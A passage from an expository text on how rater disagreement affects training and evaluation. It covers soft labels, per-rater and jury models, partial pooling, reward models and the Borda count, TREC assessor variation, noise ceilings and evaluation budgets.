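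*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels for detecting hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance on controversial topics. The researchers trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each task. Soft labels gave the highest macro-F1 in seven of the eight comparisons. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The largest gain was on hate speech, where RoBERTa's macro-F1 rose from 48.6 to 72.3.

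That gain probably owes more to a weak baseline than to soft labels. Answering "not hateful" every time would have been right for about 91.5 percent of the posts, with a macro-F1 of 47.8, and BERT trained on majority labels scored almost exactly the same. RoBERTa did barely better. Models trained on majority labels can do better than this, since Davani and colleagues' majority-label model found 69 percent of the hateful posts in the same collection. Soft labels gave higher accuracy in only three of the eight comparisons. When RoBERTa was trained to detect abusive language, the task on which raters disagreed least, soft labels gave a macro-F1 of 49.0, against 61.2 for majority labels. The more secure result is that soft-label models, which are trained to match the spread of raters' votes, matched it more closely in all eight comparisons.

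### One output per rater

A model can instead predict each rater's label separately. In Davani and colleagues' version, shared layers turn a text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each rater turns those numbers into that rater's label. The training loss adds up the errors on the labels that exist and ignores missing labels. Every rater's labels train the shared layers, so the model can predict a rater's label for a kind of text she has rarely seen.

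They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Each post had about three labels from a pool of 18 raters, who each supplied about 4,800. To compare the model with one trained on majority labels, they took a vote among its 18 predictions. The vote's F1 for predicting the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the majority-label model, so combining predictions after training worked slightly better than combining labels before it. Eighteen separate models scored only 53.5, because each learned from one rater's labels alone, and they took 158 minutes to train instead of 22.

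The method did less well on emotions in Reddit posts, which 82 raters had labelled. It beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. Some raters had labelled fewer than 100 posts, and for some emotions a rater's output had no positive examples to train on. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the method did better than the majority-label model on four of the six emotions, but most of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

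A moderator could also use the separate predictions to choose which posts to review, by picking those where the predictions vary most. On the Gab posts, the variance among the 18 predictions averaged 0.170 when the model got the majority's label wrong and 0.049 when it got it right.

However, a model trained directly to predict disagreement can find contested items better than models of individual raters. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried to predict whether four raters would disagree about which human values an argument appeals to. Inferring disagreement from predictions for each rater gave an F1 of 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 they report for random guessing. Models trained directly to predict disagreement scored 0.65 to 0.80. The direct models also learned from extra, paraphrased examples that the other approach couldn't use, so the gap may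 be somewhat exaggerated. Still, a project that only needs to know which messages people in the office will disagree about should train a model to predict that directly.

### Rater embeddings and juries

Thousands of raters with a few labels each are too many for separate outputs. An embedding model describes each rater by a short list of numbers, which it learns along with everything else. Xu and Jurgens write such models in a general form:

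probability of each label = softmax(φ(*h*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ))

Here *h*ᵢ is the list of numbers for item *i*, *e*ⱼ is the list for rater *j*, φ is a learned function that combines them, and softmax turns the result into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, one number in *h*ᵢ might reflect whether a message is about parking, and one in *e*ⱼ whether the rater cares about parking. The model doesn't need data on who drives. Raters who label alike get similar numbers, so one driver's labels help predict another's. A new rater has no such numbers until she has labelled something.

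Gordon and colleagues used embeddings to let a developer choose, after training, whose views count. They had 107,620 comments with five ratings each from a pool of 17,280 people, most of whom had rated about 20 comments. Their model combines embeddings of the comment, the rater and the rater's groups, and predicts every rater's score for a new comment. The developer then describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws many such juries from the pool, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It also reports how often juries of the same make-up reached a different verdict, and can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

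On comments not used in training, the model's average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for the shared model. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so the groups accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The gap in error between Black and Asian raters also nearly closed, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

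Gordon and colleagues then asked content moderators to design juries for a hypothetical platform. In the 16 juries they analysed, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that of the original pool, and the juries changed 14 percent of the decisions. Designing a jury makes the choice of raters visible and open to argument, which merging labels doesn't. But someone still has to choose the jurors, and their votes are predictions of how people who never saw the comment would label it. A jury also produces one verdict for everybody, so it suits a shared inbox better than a personal one.

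| Training method | What it needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Merged labels | One label per item | One label for everybody |
| Soft labels | Several labels per item, without names | How a group would split |
| One output per rater | Names, and ideally 1,000 or more labels from each rater | The label of each known rater |
| Rater embeddings | Names, and perhaps 20 or more labels from each rater | The label of each known rater |
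| Jury learning | The same, plus the traits used to choose jurors | The verdict of a chosen mix of raters |

### How much weight a few labels deserve

Shared layers and embeddings are both forms of partial pooling, as are the shared and personal weights in Gmail's Priority Inbox. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose colleagues grade messages about bank details from 0 to 4, and we want to estimate the payroll clerk's typical grade from a few of her labels. Partial pooling moves the estimate from the group's mean towards her own average:

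estimate = (1 − *w*) × group mean + *w* × own average

*w* = *t* / (*t* + *s*/*n*)

Here *t* is the variance between people's true typical grades, *s* is the variance of the noise in a single label and *n* is the number of labels the clerk has given, so *s*/*n* is the variance of the noise left in her average. If *t* = 0.25 and *s* = 1, four labels give a weight of 0.5 and twelve give 0.75. With a group mean of 2 and an average of 3 for the clerk, the estimate would be 2.5 after four labels and 2.75 after twelve. The weight equals the reliability that the Spearman–Brown formula gives for an average of *n* ratings, with one person's labels in place of several raters'.

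The formula also shows when a personal estimate is more accurate than a shared one. The table gives the expected squared error, averaged over people, for each way of estimating a typical grade.

| Labels from the person | Weight on own average | Error of group mean | Error of own average | Error of partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
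| 12 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A purely personal estimate is worse than the shared one until the person has given more than *s*/*t* labels, which is four here. If people differed less, with a *t* of 0.05, each person would have to give more than 20. Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row, although its advantage over the personal estimate nearly disappears once a person has given many labels. A real filter must learn grades for many kinds of message at once, so it needs far more labels than in this example.

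These errors are averages over people, and the pooled estimate can be worse for someone unusual. If the clerk's true grade is a full point above the group's mean, the pooled estimate with four labels is half a point too low on average. Its expected squared error is then 0.31, compared with 0.25 for her own average. Pulling her estimate towards colleagues with similar priorities, instead of the whole office, would help if there are any. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes this approach by grouping raters who agree with one another and training on each group's labels. On several subjective tasks, its group models outperformed both majority-vote models and models of individual raters.

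### The 2025 shared task

Researchers compare these methods in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The two tasks were to predict how raters would split on each item and to predict each rater's label. The four data sets covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. The last data set used Weber-Genzel and colleagues' labels.

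*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won both tasks. The system prompts a 12-billion-parameter language model with examples of a rater's past labels, followed by the new item, and reads off the probability of each possible answer. Sorensen and Choi had also trained the model on other data sets about human variation and on the competition's own data. To see how much the past labels contributed, they repeated the test with only one example per rater.

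| | Irony | Sarcasm | Same question | Sentence follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 506 | 872 | 4 | 4 |
| Average training labels per rater | 120 | 29 | 400 | 361 |
| Error of always giving the most common label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Winner's error with one example | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Winner's error with 16 to 35 examples | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Lowest error of any team | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.080 | 0.124 |

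(For irony and the last data set, the error is the share of wrong labels. For the other two, it is the average distance from the rater's grade as a share of the scale.)

A rater's past labels helped on all four data sets, but by very different amounts. On irony, always answering "not ironic" was wrong 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for the best system. No other team did significantly better than the constant answer. Results were much better on the two data sets where the same four people had labelled every item and written reasons for their labels. The leading systems also used those reasons. Each of these two test sets had only 50 items, so their figures are less certain.

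The three leading teams also predicted how raters would split by predicting each rater's label and then combining the predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the team that came second in both tasks, reports that this approach was competitive but also describes direct training on label shares as promising. A result on irony supports direct training, since a team that used no information about the raters scored 0.428 for predicting the split, a statistical tie with the winner's 0.422. If a developer only wants to know how a group will divide, modelling each member may not be worth the effort.

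Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well the systems would predict the labels of new raters.

### What demographic traits predict

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether traits such as age and gender help a model predict labels from people who are not in its training data. The study used about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's label from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an arbitrary number that identified the person.

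For raters in the training data, traits improved the predictions on all five tasks, but the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the number made little difference. For raters not in the training data, traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains from traits came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique. The model had used the combination to identify each of these raters and learned their individual habits, not a general link between, say, age and politeness ratings. This may also explain part of the gain from groups in Gordon and colleagues' model, which was given seven traits of each rater and tested on the same raters it was trained on.

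Sorensen and Choi found something similar. Removing demographic traits from their prompts raised the error on the irony data set from 0.289 to 0.295 and made no significant difference on the other three. One competing team found nationality and ethnicity useful, but it too was predicting labels for raters in its training data.

Groups can still differ. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that political and racial attitudes are linked to judgements of toxicity, and that moral values affect judgements of offence more than geography does. But a real difference between groups can be of little use for predicting one member's label. If 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of an equally large one would call a message offensive, knowing a person's group raises the chance of guessing their label correctly from 50 to 55 percent. In an office, a person's job probably predicts what is important to them much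 better than age does. A company could check this by testing its model on colleagues whose labels it left out of training.

Asking newcomers a few well-chosen questions may work better than asking about their traits. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of 19 values, such as humility or tradition. Each person also answered the same 25 calibration questions. The researchers had chosen these in a smaller study because the differences between people's answers to them were the most informative.

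| A person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| An untrained language model | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| A shared model trained on high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
| The shared model adjusted with the person's 25 answers | 0.334 |

The adjusted model agreed with people better than they agreed with one another, but the shared model had already achieved more than two thirds of that improvement. The test used new posts but the same people, and 25 answers can identify a person even more precisely than a few traits can, so some of the gain from adjustment may again come from recognising individuals. Epstein and colleagues' questions are a promising way to start a personal filter, but a test on new people would be more convincing.

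### Preference training for language models

Developers also use people's disagreeing judgements to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Developers usually train the reward model without information about who made each choice.

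Suppose an assistant can summarise an inbox in a short (a), medium (b) or long (c) form. Sixty percent of the staff rank the forms a, b, c from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them b, c, a. The table shows the share of staff who prefer each form in every pairing.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, short | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| b, medium | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
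| c, long | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers the short summary to each alternative, but the medium one wins the most comparisons in total, because everyone prefers it to the long one. Ranking options by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward models rank answers in the same order as this rule, given unlimited data in which every pair is equally common.

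The reason lies in how the scores relate to the choices. If *u*(*x*) is the score of answer *x*, the model assumes that

probability that *x* beats *y* = e^*u*(*x*) / (e^*u*(*x*) + e^*u*(*y*))

Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an answer with more total wins must get a higher score. Here the scores are about 1.24 for a, 1.55 for b and 0 for c. The model then predicts that people choose a over b 42 percent of the time, but they actually do so 60 percent of the time. No set of scores can match all three pairings, because one scale can't describe two groups with different tastes.

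Choosing the medium summary (b) is not necessarily a mistake, because it is nobody's last choice, while the short one (a) is the last choice of 40 percent. But the result depends on which other answers the developer included. Without the long summary, which is nobody's first choice, a would have beaten b by 0.6 to 0.4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that real chatbots choose from a vast range of possible answers and change as developers collect data, so results about voting among a few fixed options only partly apply to them.

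Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. If the information is worth −1 to the 80 percent of users who find it a slight nuisance and 10 to the other 20 percent, then including it is worth 1.2 on average but loses 80 percent of comparisons. The reward model therefore learns to score responses higher without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the rater cares. An importance filter trained on comparisons could lose rare but vital messages in the same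 way.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends on something the data doesn't record. They tested the model on a data set in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half, with no label to show which criterion applied. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 percent of prompts designed to elicit one. The new model did no better when they used its average scores, but judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced the figure to 13.4 percent. Accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. For the inbox summaries, judging by the low end would favour the medium one.

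Later reward models are designed to recover the hidden context for each user. According to Epstein and colleagues, some take a written profile of the user as input, and others represent the user's type as a hidden variable. To see how a model could infer the type, suppose people choosing between the summaries go against their own ranking one time in ten. A new user who picks the short summary over the long one then has a 93 percent chance of belonging to the 60 percent group, up from 60 percent before the choice. A choice between the medium and long summaries would give no information about the user's group, because both groups prefer the medium one. Which questions a company asks new users therefore matters as much as how many it asks. Until the user's group is clear, the medium summary is the safer choice, because a wrong guess could give someone the short summary when they like it least.

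## What disagreement does to test sets

Like training labels, test labels come from people who disagree. Search researchers studied this problem decades ago, and their main finding was that changing the assessors changes every system's score but hardly changes which systems score higher than others. This still largely holds, but we can't infer from it whether a system shows each person what matters to them.

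### Different assessors, nearly the same order

Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, complained that assessors' judgements vary widely and that almost nobody had studied how this affects test results. Ellen Voorhees of NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, soon ran an experiment to study the effect. She presented it at a conference (Voorhees, 1998) and published it in a journal as *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000).

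The data came from an early round of TREC in which 33 systems searched the same documents for 49 topics. The author of each topic judged the documents the systems had ranked highest. Two other assessors then judged a sample of up to 200 documents the author had called relevant and 200 the author had not. Voorhees dropped one topic because one of the new assessors found nothing relevant to it.

The assessors disagreed a great deal. On the sampled documents, the two new sets of labels had overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 with the author's. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that these figures are too high. The sample included 91 percent of the documents that the authors had called relevant but only 14 percent of the others, so it left out most of the documents that only a new assessor would have called relevant. For all the judged documents, it estimates overlaps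 of 0.30 and 0.35.

Each of the 48 topics has three sets of labels, so choosing one assessor per topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible test sets, with no obvious reason to prefer any of them. Voorhees ranked the 33 systems using different combinations and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.938, according to NIST, so two test sets would typically rank only about 16 of the 528 pairs of systems in opposite orders. Voorhees got similar results with other queries, measures and kinds of assessor, and with labels that combined several opinions.

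Older experiments had similar results. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes one from 1970 in which three aerodynamics experts rejudged the results of 42 searches. The original test had compared 19 ways of indexing documents, and the experts' labels ranked them in almost the same order as the original labels, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

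The systems' scores changed with the assessor. In the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warns that a system's absolute score means little and that only comparisons on the same collection are valid. A developer can say that one system beat another on the test topics, but not that the better system finds 40 percent of what people want.

### Why averaging keeps the order stable

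When two systems are compared, a new assessor who is stricter lowers both systems' scores but mostly leaves their order unchanged. A new assessor may also happen to prefer the documents that one system found for a topic, which changes the difference between the systems' scores. On the next topic, another assessor's preferences may favour the other system, so these effects partly cancel over many topics.

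Suppose system X leads system Y by 0.03 on average, and a change of assessor shifts the difference on each topic by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10. On a single topic with the average lead, the new assessor would reverse the order 38 percent of the time. Averaged over 48 topics, the shift has a standard deviation of 0.10/√48 = 0.014, and the order would reverse about 2 percent of the time. If X led by only 0.005, the order would still reverse about 36 percent of the time. A high tau therefore partly reflects how far apart the systems are, and is little evidence that the order of two nearly tied systems would hold under a different assessor.

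The shifts also need to be independent from topic to topic to cancel out. TREC's design helped because NIST divided the topics among 14 assessors, so no one person's preferences could affect every topic. If all the new assessors had liked long documents, they would have favoured the same systems on every topic, and averaging wouldn't have removed the effect. This problem is extreme for labels of personal importance, because one person judges every message in an inbox, and the payroll clerk's interest in bank details affects the labels throughout.

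### Relabelling a modern test set

The old collections had written descriptions of what the searcher wanted, yes-or-no labels and fairly long documents. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a modern collection, TREC Deep Learning 2019. Its 43 queries come from Bing's search logs and have no descriptions, and its short passages are graded from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Researchers have also used this collection so often that they might have fitted their systems to its labels.

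Eight academics who study search supplied new labels, with two working on each query. They judged every passage that the original assessor had graded 1 or higher, plus a sample of those graded 0. They knew earlier labels existed but couldn't see them. The table gives the range of agreement across the four pairs.

| Agreement between | Four grades | Relevant or not |
|---|---|---|
| The original assessor and both new raters (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.17–0.28 | 0.31–0.44 |
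| The two new raters (Cohen's kappa) | 0.19–0.27 | 0.34–0.47 |

Fleiss' kappa counts every disagreement equally, however far apart the two grades are, which explains part of the low agreement on the four-grade scale. In a pilot on ten queries, the raters had trouble telling relevant passages from highly relevant ones. They gave the top grade to 12 percent of passages, compared with 1.5 percent in the original labels.

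The raters also wrote down what they thought each searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (a speech disorder), one imagined a patient's brother or sister who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types, and rejected almost every passage. Kappa for this query was 0.06. Kappa was almost as low, at 0.08, for "is cdg airport in main paris", although both raters thought the searcher wanted the distance from the airport to the city. They disagreed about passages that said only that the airport is near Paris, which one rated partly relevant and the other rejected.

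### A trial with fixed descriptions

If raters disagree because they imagine different searchers, giving them the same description should reduce disagreement. Parry and colleagues tested this on three queries, which had shown low, medium and high agreement. They wrote two descriptions for each query, gave one to half the raters and the other to the rest, and had everyone label the same passages.

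Kappa was 24 percent higher on the middling query than on the hard one in one group, and 46 percent higher in the other. From the middling query to the easy one, it fell 8 percent in one group and rose 19 percent in the other. Raters who had different descriptions also agreed well in several cases. Parry and colleagues conclude that a fixed description reduces ambiguity, but that the main cause of disagreement is the wording of the query, whatever description comes with it.

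The trial can't really support the first conclusion, because these figures compare one query with another. To measure a description's effect, a study would have to compare agreement on the same query with and without it, using raters who hadn't seen the query before. The second conclusion is plausible, since the hard query stayed hard, but it rests on only three queries. The airport example also suggests that a description of the searcher isn't enough, because the two raters there needed a rule for what counts as partly relevant.

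### What happened to the ranking of systems

Despite the low agreement, the order of the systems again changed little. Tau between the original ranking and rankings from the new labels averaged 0.879, or 0.897 when the researchers mixed original and new labels as Voorhees had done. At 0.897, two rankings order about 5 percent of system pairs differently. That is slightly better than the older study's result if its tau was 0.890, as Parry and colleagues report, but worse if it was 0.938, the figure NIST gives, which would mean about 3 percent of pairs.

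Older word-matching systems mostly kept their places in the ranking. Systems that use large language models, or that learned from their output, moved the most. Some of them swapped places with other neural systems in many of the 10,000 label combinations the researchers tried, even where the average difference in score was large.

Language models usually work as re-rankers, reordering candidates that a faster system has picked. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reordered candidates from BM25, a standard word-matching method, it fell significantly in the ranking of systems under the new labels. Its position was more stable when it reordered candidates from ColBERT, a neural system. RankZephyr, a smaller model that learned from larger ones, often moved up. A company that chose a re-ranker by its position under the original labels might therefore have chosen a different one if other, equally qualified assessors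 had made the labels.

### Is there a human limit?

Voorhees notes in her slides that people can't reach the theoretical maximum score on a test collection, because they disagree with the labels. Parry and colleagues measured the shortfall by averaging the two new raters' grades, ranking the passages by that average and scoring the ranking against the original labels. Its nDCG for the top ten places was 0.81. Using the lower of the two grades gave 0.76, and using the higher gave 0.79. The best systems score between 0.78 and 0.80, so this measure can no longer distinguish them from people.

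Parry and colleagues argue that a system scoring above 0.81 may have fitted the opinions of the original assessors. The query doesn't show which searcher an assessor had in mind, so a system that matches the labels better than other qualified people do may have fitted something specific to those labels. This can happen even if the system never saw the labels. Researchers keep the designs that score well on a popular test and train new systems to imitate the best old ones, which can pass on one group's preferences over the years.

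The mechanism is credible, but a score above 0.81 would be weak evidence of it. That figure describes the average of two people, and a good system could legitimately beat two people by predicting what most people would say. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.3, the average of two ratings would correlate at 0.37 with another person's rating, while the maximum possible correlation is 0.55. A system trained on the behaviour of many searchers might come closer to the general opinion than two academics do. The 0.81 figure is also uncertain by about 0.05 either way.

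The raters had an easier job than the systems, because they sorted a few hundred passages that included every one with a grade above 0, while the systems had to find those among 8.8 million. This makes it more surprising that systems score as well as the raters at the top of the list. It also inflates the raters' recall. Their averaged grades put 86 percent of the relevant passages in the first 100 places, compared with 67 percent for the best systems.

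A better test of overfitting is whether recent systems lose more than old ones when the labels change. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4o fell when it worked from BM25's candidates, but Parry and colleagues attribute that mainly to position bias, a tendency to be swayed by the order of the candidates. RankZephyr, which its developers had trained to resist this bias, moved up, as did several smaller recent models. Overfitting to the original assessors should have pulled all of these systems down. Researchers could sensibly treat 0.81 as the point at which to collect new labels before believing in further progress on this collection.

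### The noise ceiling

When people rate items on a scale, the limit that their disagreement places on a model's score has a simple formula. Suppose a model predicts the average rating of each item. If the average comes from a few people, it is a noisy estimate of what the whole population would say, so even a model that knew the population's view exactly would not match it perfectly. If *R* is the reliability of the average, then

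observed correlation = correlation with the population's view × √*R*

A perfect model has a correlation of 1 with the population's view, so √*R* is the highest correlation any model can be expected to have with the test labels. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that plans walking routes through streets that feel safe. The system uses a language model to describe photographs of each street, then predicts from the description how risky the street feels. The test used 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs of Huddersfield, in northern England, collected in 70 sessions. Participants imagined standing in the street and rated how safe they would feel from 1 to 5. Two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average.

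To estimate reliability, the researchers randomly split each photograph's raters into two halves and correlated the halves' averages. The mean correlation over 2,000 such splits was 0.356. Each half had only half the ratings, so they used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full average as 2 × 0.356/1.356 = 0.525. The ceiling on a system's correlation with the average ratings is therefore √0.525, or about 0.72 (they report 0.737, which would require a reliability of 0.543). The system's predictions correlated at 0.262 with the average ratings, about 36 percent of the ceiling.

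More raters would raise the ceiling, which the study estimates at 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. These figures are approximate because most photographs had about five ratings, while 16 had more than 60. They also apply only to similar raters and photographs. A more varied set of photographs, from dark alleys to busy squares, would give more reliable averages and a higher ceiling.

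Knowing the ceiling that rater disagreement sets helps to explain a disappointing result. Parkinson and colleagues built a second version of the system that scored 44 percent higher on their development benchmark, which had only 49 photographs. In Huddersfield, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.250, no better than the first version's. The two versions' predictions correlated with each other at only 0.155, and the researchers suggest that some shared external constraint limited both. Rater disagreement can't be that constraint, because both versions were far below the ceiling. A more likely reason for the result is that the benchmark was small and its photographs came from elsewhere.

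### A ceiling for the average person

Like the Spearman–Brown formula, the noise ceiling counts lasting differences between raters as noise. In Huddersfield, participants who said they were women or girls rated all three of the system's risk classes as less safe than other participants did. The system's predictions also correlated better with their ratings (0.261 against 0.138), though that difference could easily be chance. If some people consistently feel less safe than others in certain streets, a model that used information about the person walking could predict that person's ratings better than a model of the average person.

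The same distinction matters for importance. In a large office where any two colleagues' marks correlate at 0.375, as A's and B's do, a filter that gives each message one score for everybody can correlate with colleagues' marks at no more than √0.375 = 0.61 on average. The limit for a personal filter depends on how consistently that person marks the same messages. A's two rounds of labels correlated at 0.81, so a personal filter for A could reach √0.81 = 0.90.

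A developer who reports the first limit as "human disagreement" might conclude that nothing better than 0.61 is possible. Repeat labels from the same people are the only way to measure how much better a personal filter could do.

### More items or more raters

A team with a budget of 1,000 labels can have one person label 1,000 items, ten people label 100 items each, or anything in between. Search researchers have traditionally used one assessor per topic. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, the usual significance tests account for variation in topics but treat the assessors as fixed. They therefore don't test whether one system would still beat another if different people had done the labeling.

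In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulations to study the choice between more items and more ratings per item. They fitted statistical models to real ratings, then generated answers from a large pool of raters and from two artificial systems. One system answered exactly as people do and the other had some error added, so a good test should show that the first is better. For many common measures, 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few. With a fixed budget, the results were sometimes most dependable with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings on each.

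The benefit of collecting more ratings per item depends on what the test measures. If a system has to match each item's average rating, an average of three ratings is so noisy that a perfect system looks almost as bad as a flawed one. Collecting more ratings per item reduces that noise, but adding more items doesn't. If the test only counts how often a system agrees with the most common label, a few ratings per item can be enough.

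Homan and colleagues treated the ratings of each item as coming from strangers. In most projects the same person rates many items, and a rater who likes one system's style will favour it every time. Suppose the same *K* raters each compare two systems on the same *N* items. The variance of the measured difference between the systems is then

variance = *a*/*N* + *b*/*K* + *c*/(*NK*)

Here *a* is how much the difference varies between items, *b* is how much it varies between raters, and *c* is the remaining variation. The table uses *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.50. The standard error is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of a chance error.

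| Items | Raters | Standard error | Standard error if the analysis ignores raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.103 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.055 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.103 | 0.102 |

An analysis that ignores raters leaves out *b*/*K*, so a single rater with 1,000 items looks like the most precise design when it is one of the two worst. Adding items doesn't reduce *b*/*K*, because it doesn't depend on *N*. But a team could give different items to different raters, as TREC did with its topics, and the raters' preferences would partly cancel out.

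Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked individual raters across items in real data. They repeatedly sampled items and raters from existing collections and compared a simulated system that answered like the raters with one in which they had scrambled 30 percent of the answers. In one collection, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. Another was the toxicity ratings that Gordon and colleagues used, in which people rated online comments in batches of 20. The table gives the smallest budget they tried that was enough to detect the difference between the two systems at the usual 5 percent level, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

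| Collection and measure | Ignoring raters | Following raters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, matching the most common label | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| Safety, matching the spread of labels | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity, matching the most common label | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity, matching the spread of labels | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

Even with the same budget, the evidence weakened. For the most common safety label, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the systems were equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045. Studies that ignore which rater rated which item therefore overstate the certainty of their results.

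The best number of ratings ranged from 1 to 100, so there is no general rule. Pandita and colleagues also scrambled answers at random, while a real system tends to fail on particular kinds of item, such as messages with attachments. A test needs many items to catch such failures. The more useful lesson is to record which rater gave each label, because this analysis is impossible without it.

Testing the effect of new assessors can take only a little relabelling. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* got good results from relabelling just 20 relevant and 20 irrelevant documents per topic. It used the new labels to estimate how often a second assessor would change a label, depending on how highly the systems had ranked the document, and then simulated thousands of alternative sets of labels.

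### A stable order can still be the wrong one

All these methods concern a test's reliability. Its validity depends on whether the result applies to the people who will use the system. Saracevic reports that Harter dismissed the early studies of the effect of changing assessors because they left out the circumstances of real users. Voorhees's experiment is open to the same objection, since all three sets of labels came from TREC's assessors. According to her slides, one assumption behind shared collections is that a single set of judgements represents the whole population of users.

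Suppose an office has eight sales staff and two payroll clerks. Filter X finds 90 percent of the messages that matter to each salesperson but only 30 percent of those that matter to each clerk, while filter Y finds 75 percent for everyone. X scores higher on majority labels, which follow the sales staff, and would do so again if another panel with the same mix of jobs relabelled everything. X also has the higher average across people, at 78 percent to Y's 75. None of these comparisons shows that Y is much better for the clerks.

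Shared labels can also lower the score of a personal filter that is correct. Suppose A and B each mark 20 of 100 messages as important, with ten in common, and the test set counts a message as important only if both marked it. If each has a filter that shows exactly the 20 messages they marked, the test set counts ten of those as mistakes, so each filter's accuracy is 90 percent. A single filter that shows both people only the ten shared messages scores 100 percent, although it misses half of what matters to each. A new panel of assessors could not correct this, because each message would still have only one label.

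### Testing for personal importance

A test of personal importance needs labels from the people concerned. Saracevic distinguishes four sources of gold labels in search tests: the person who asked the question, a specialist standing in for that person, an information professional, and a bystander such as a student. Researchers use the first source least often. Wilfrid Lancaster used it in the 1960s to evaluate MEDLARS, a computerised index of medical literature, by having users judge the results of 299 of their own requests. On average, half of the articles they received were relevant, and the system found 58 percent of the relevant ones. Lancaster cautioned that these averages could mislead, because some searches did well on both measures and others missed most of what the user needed.

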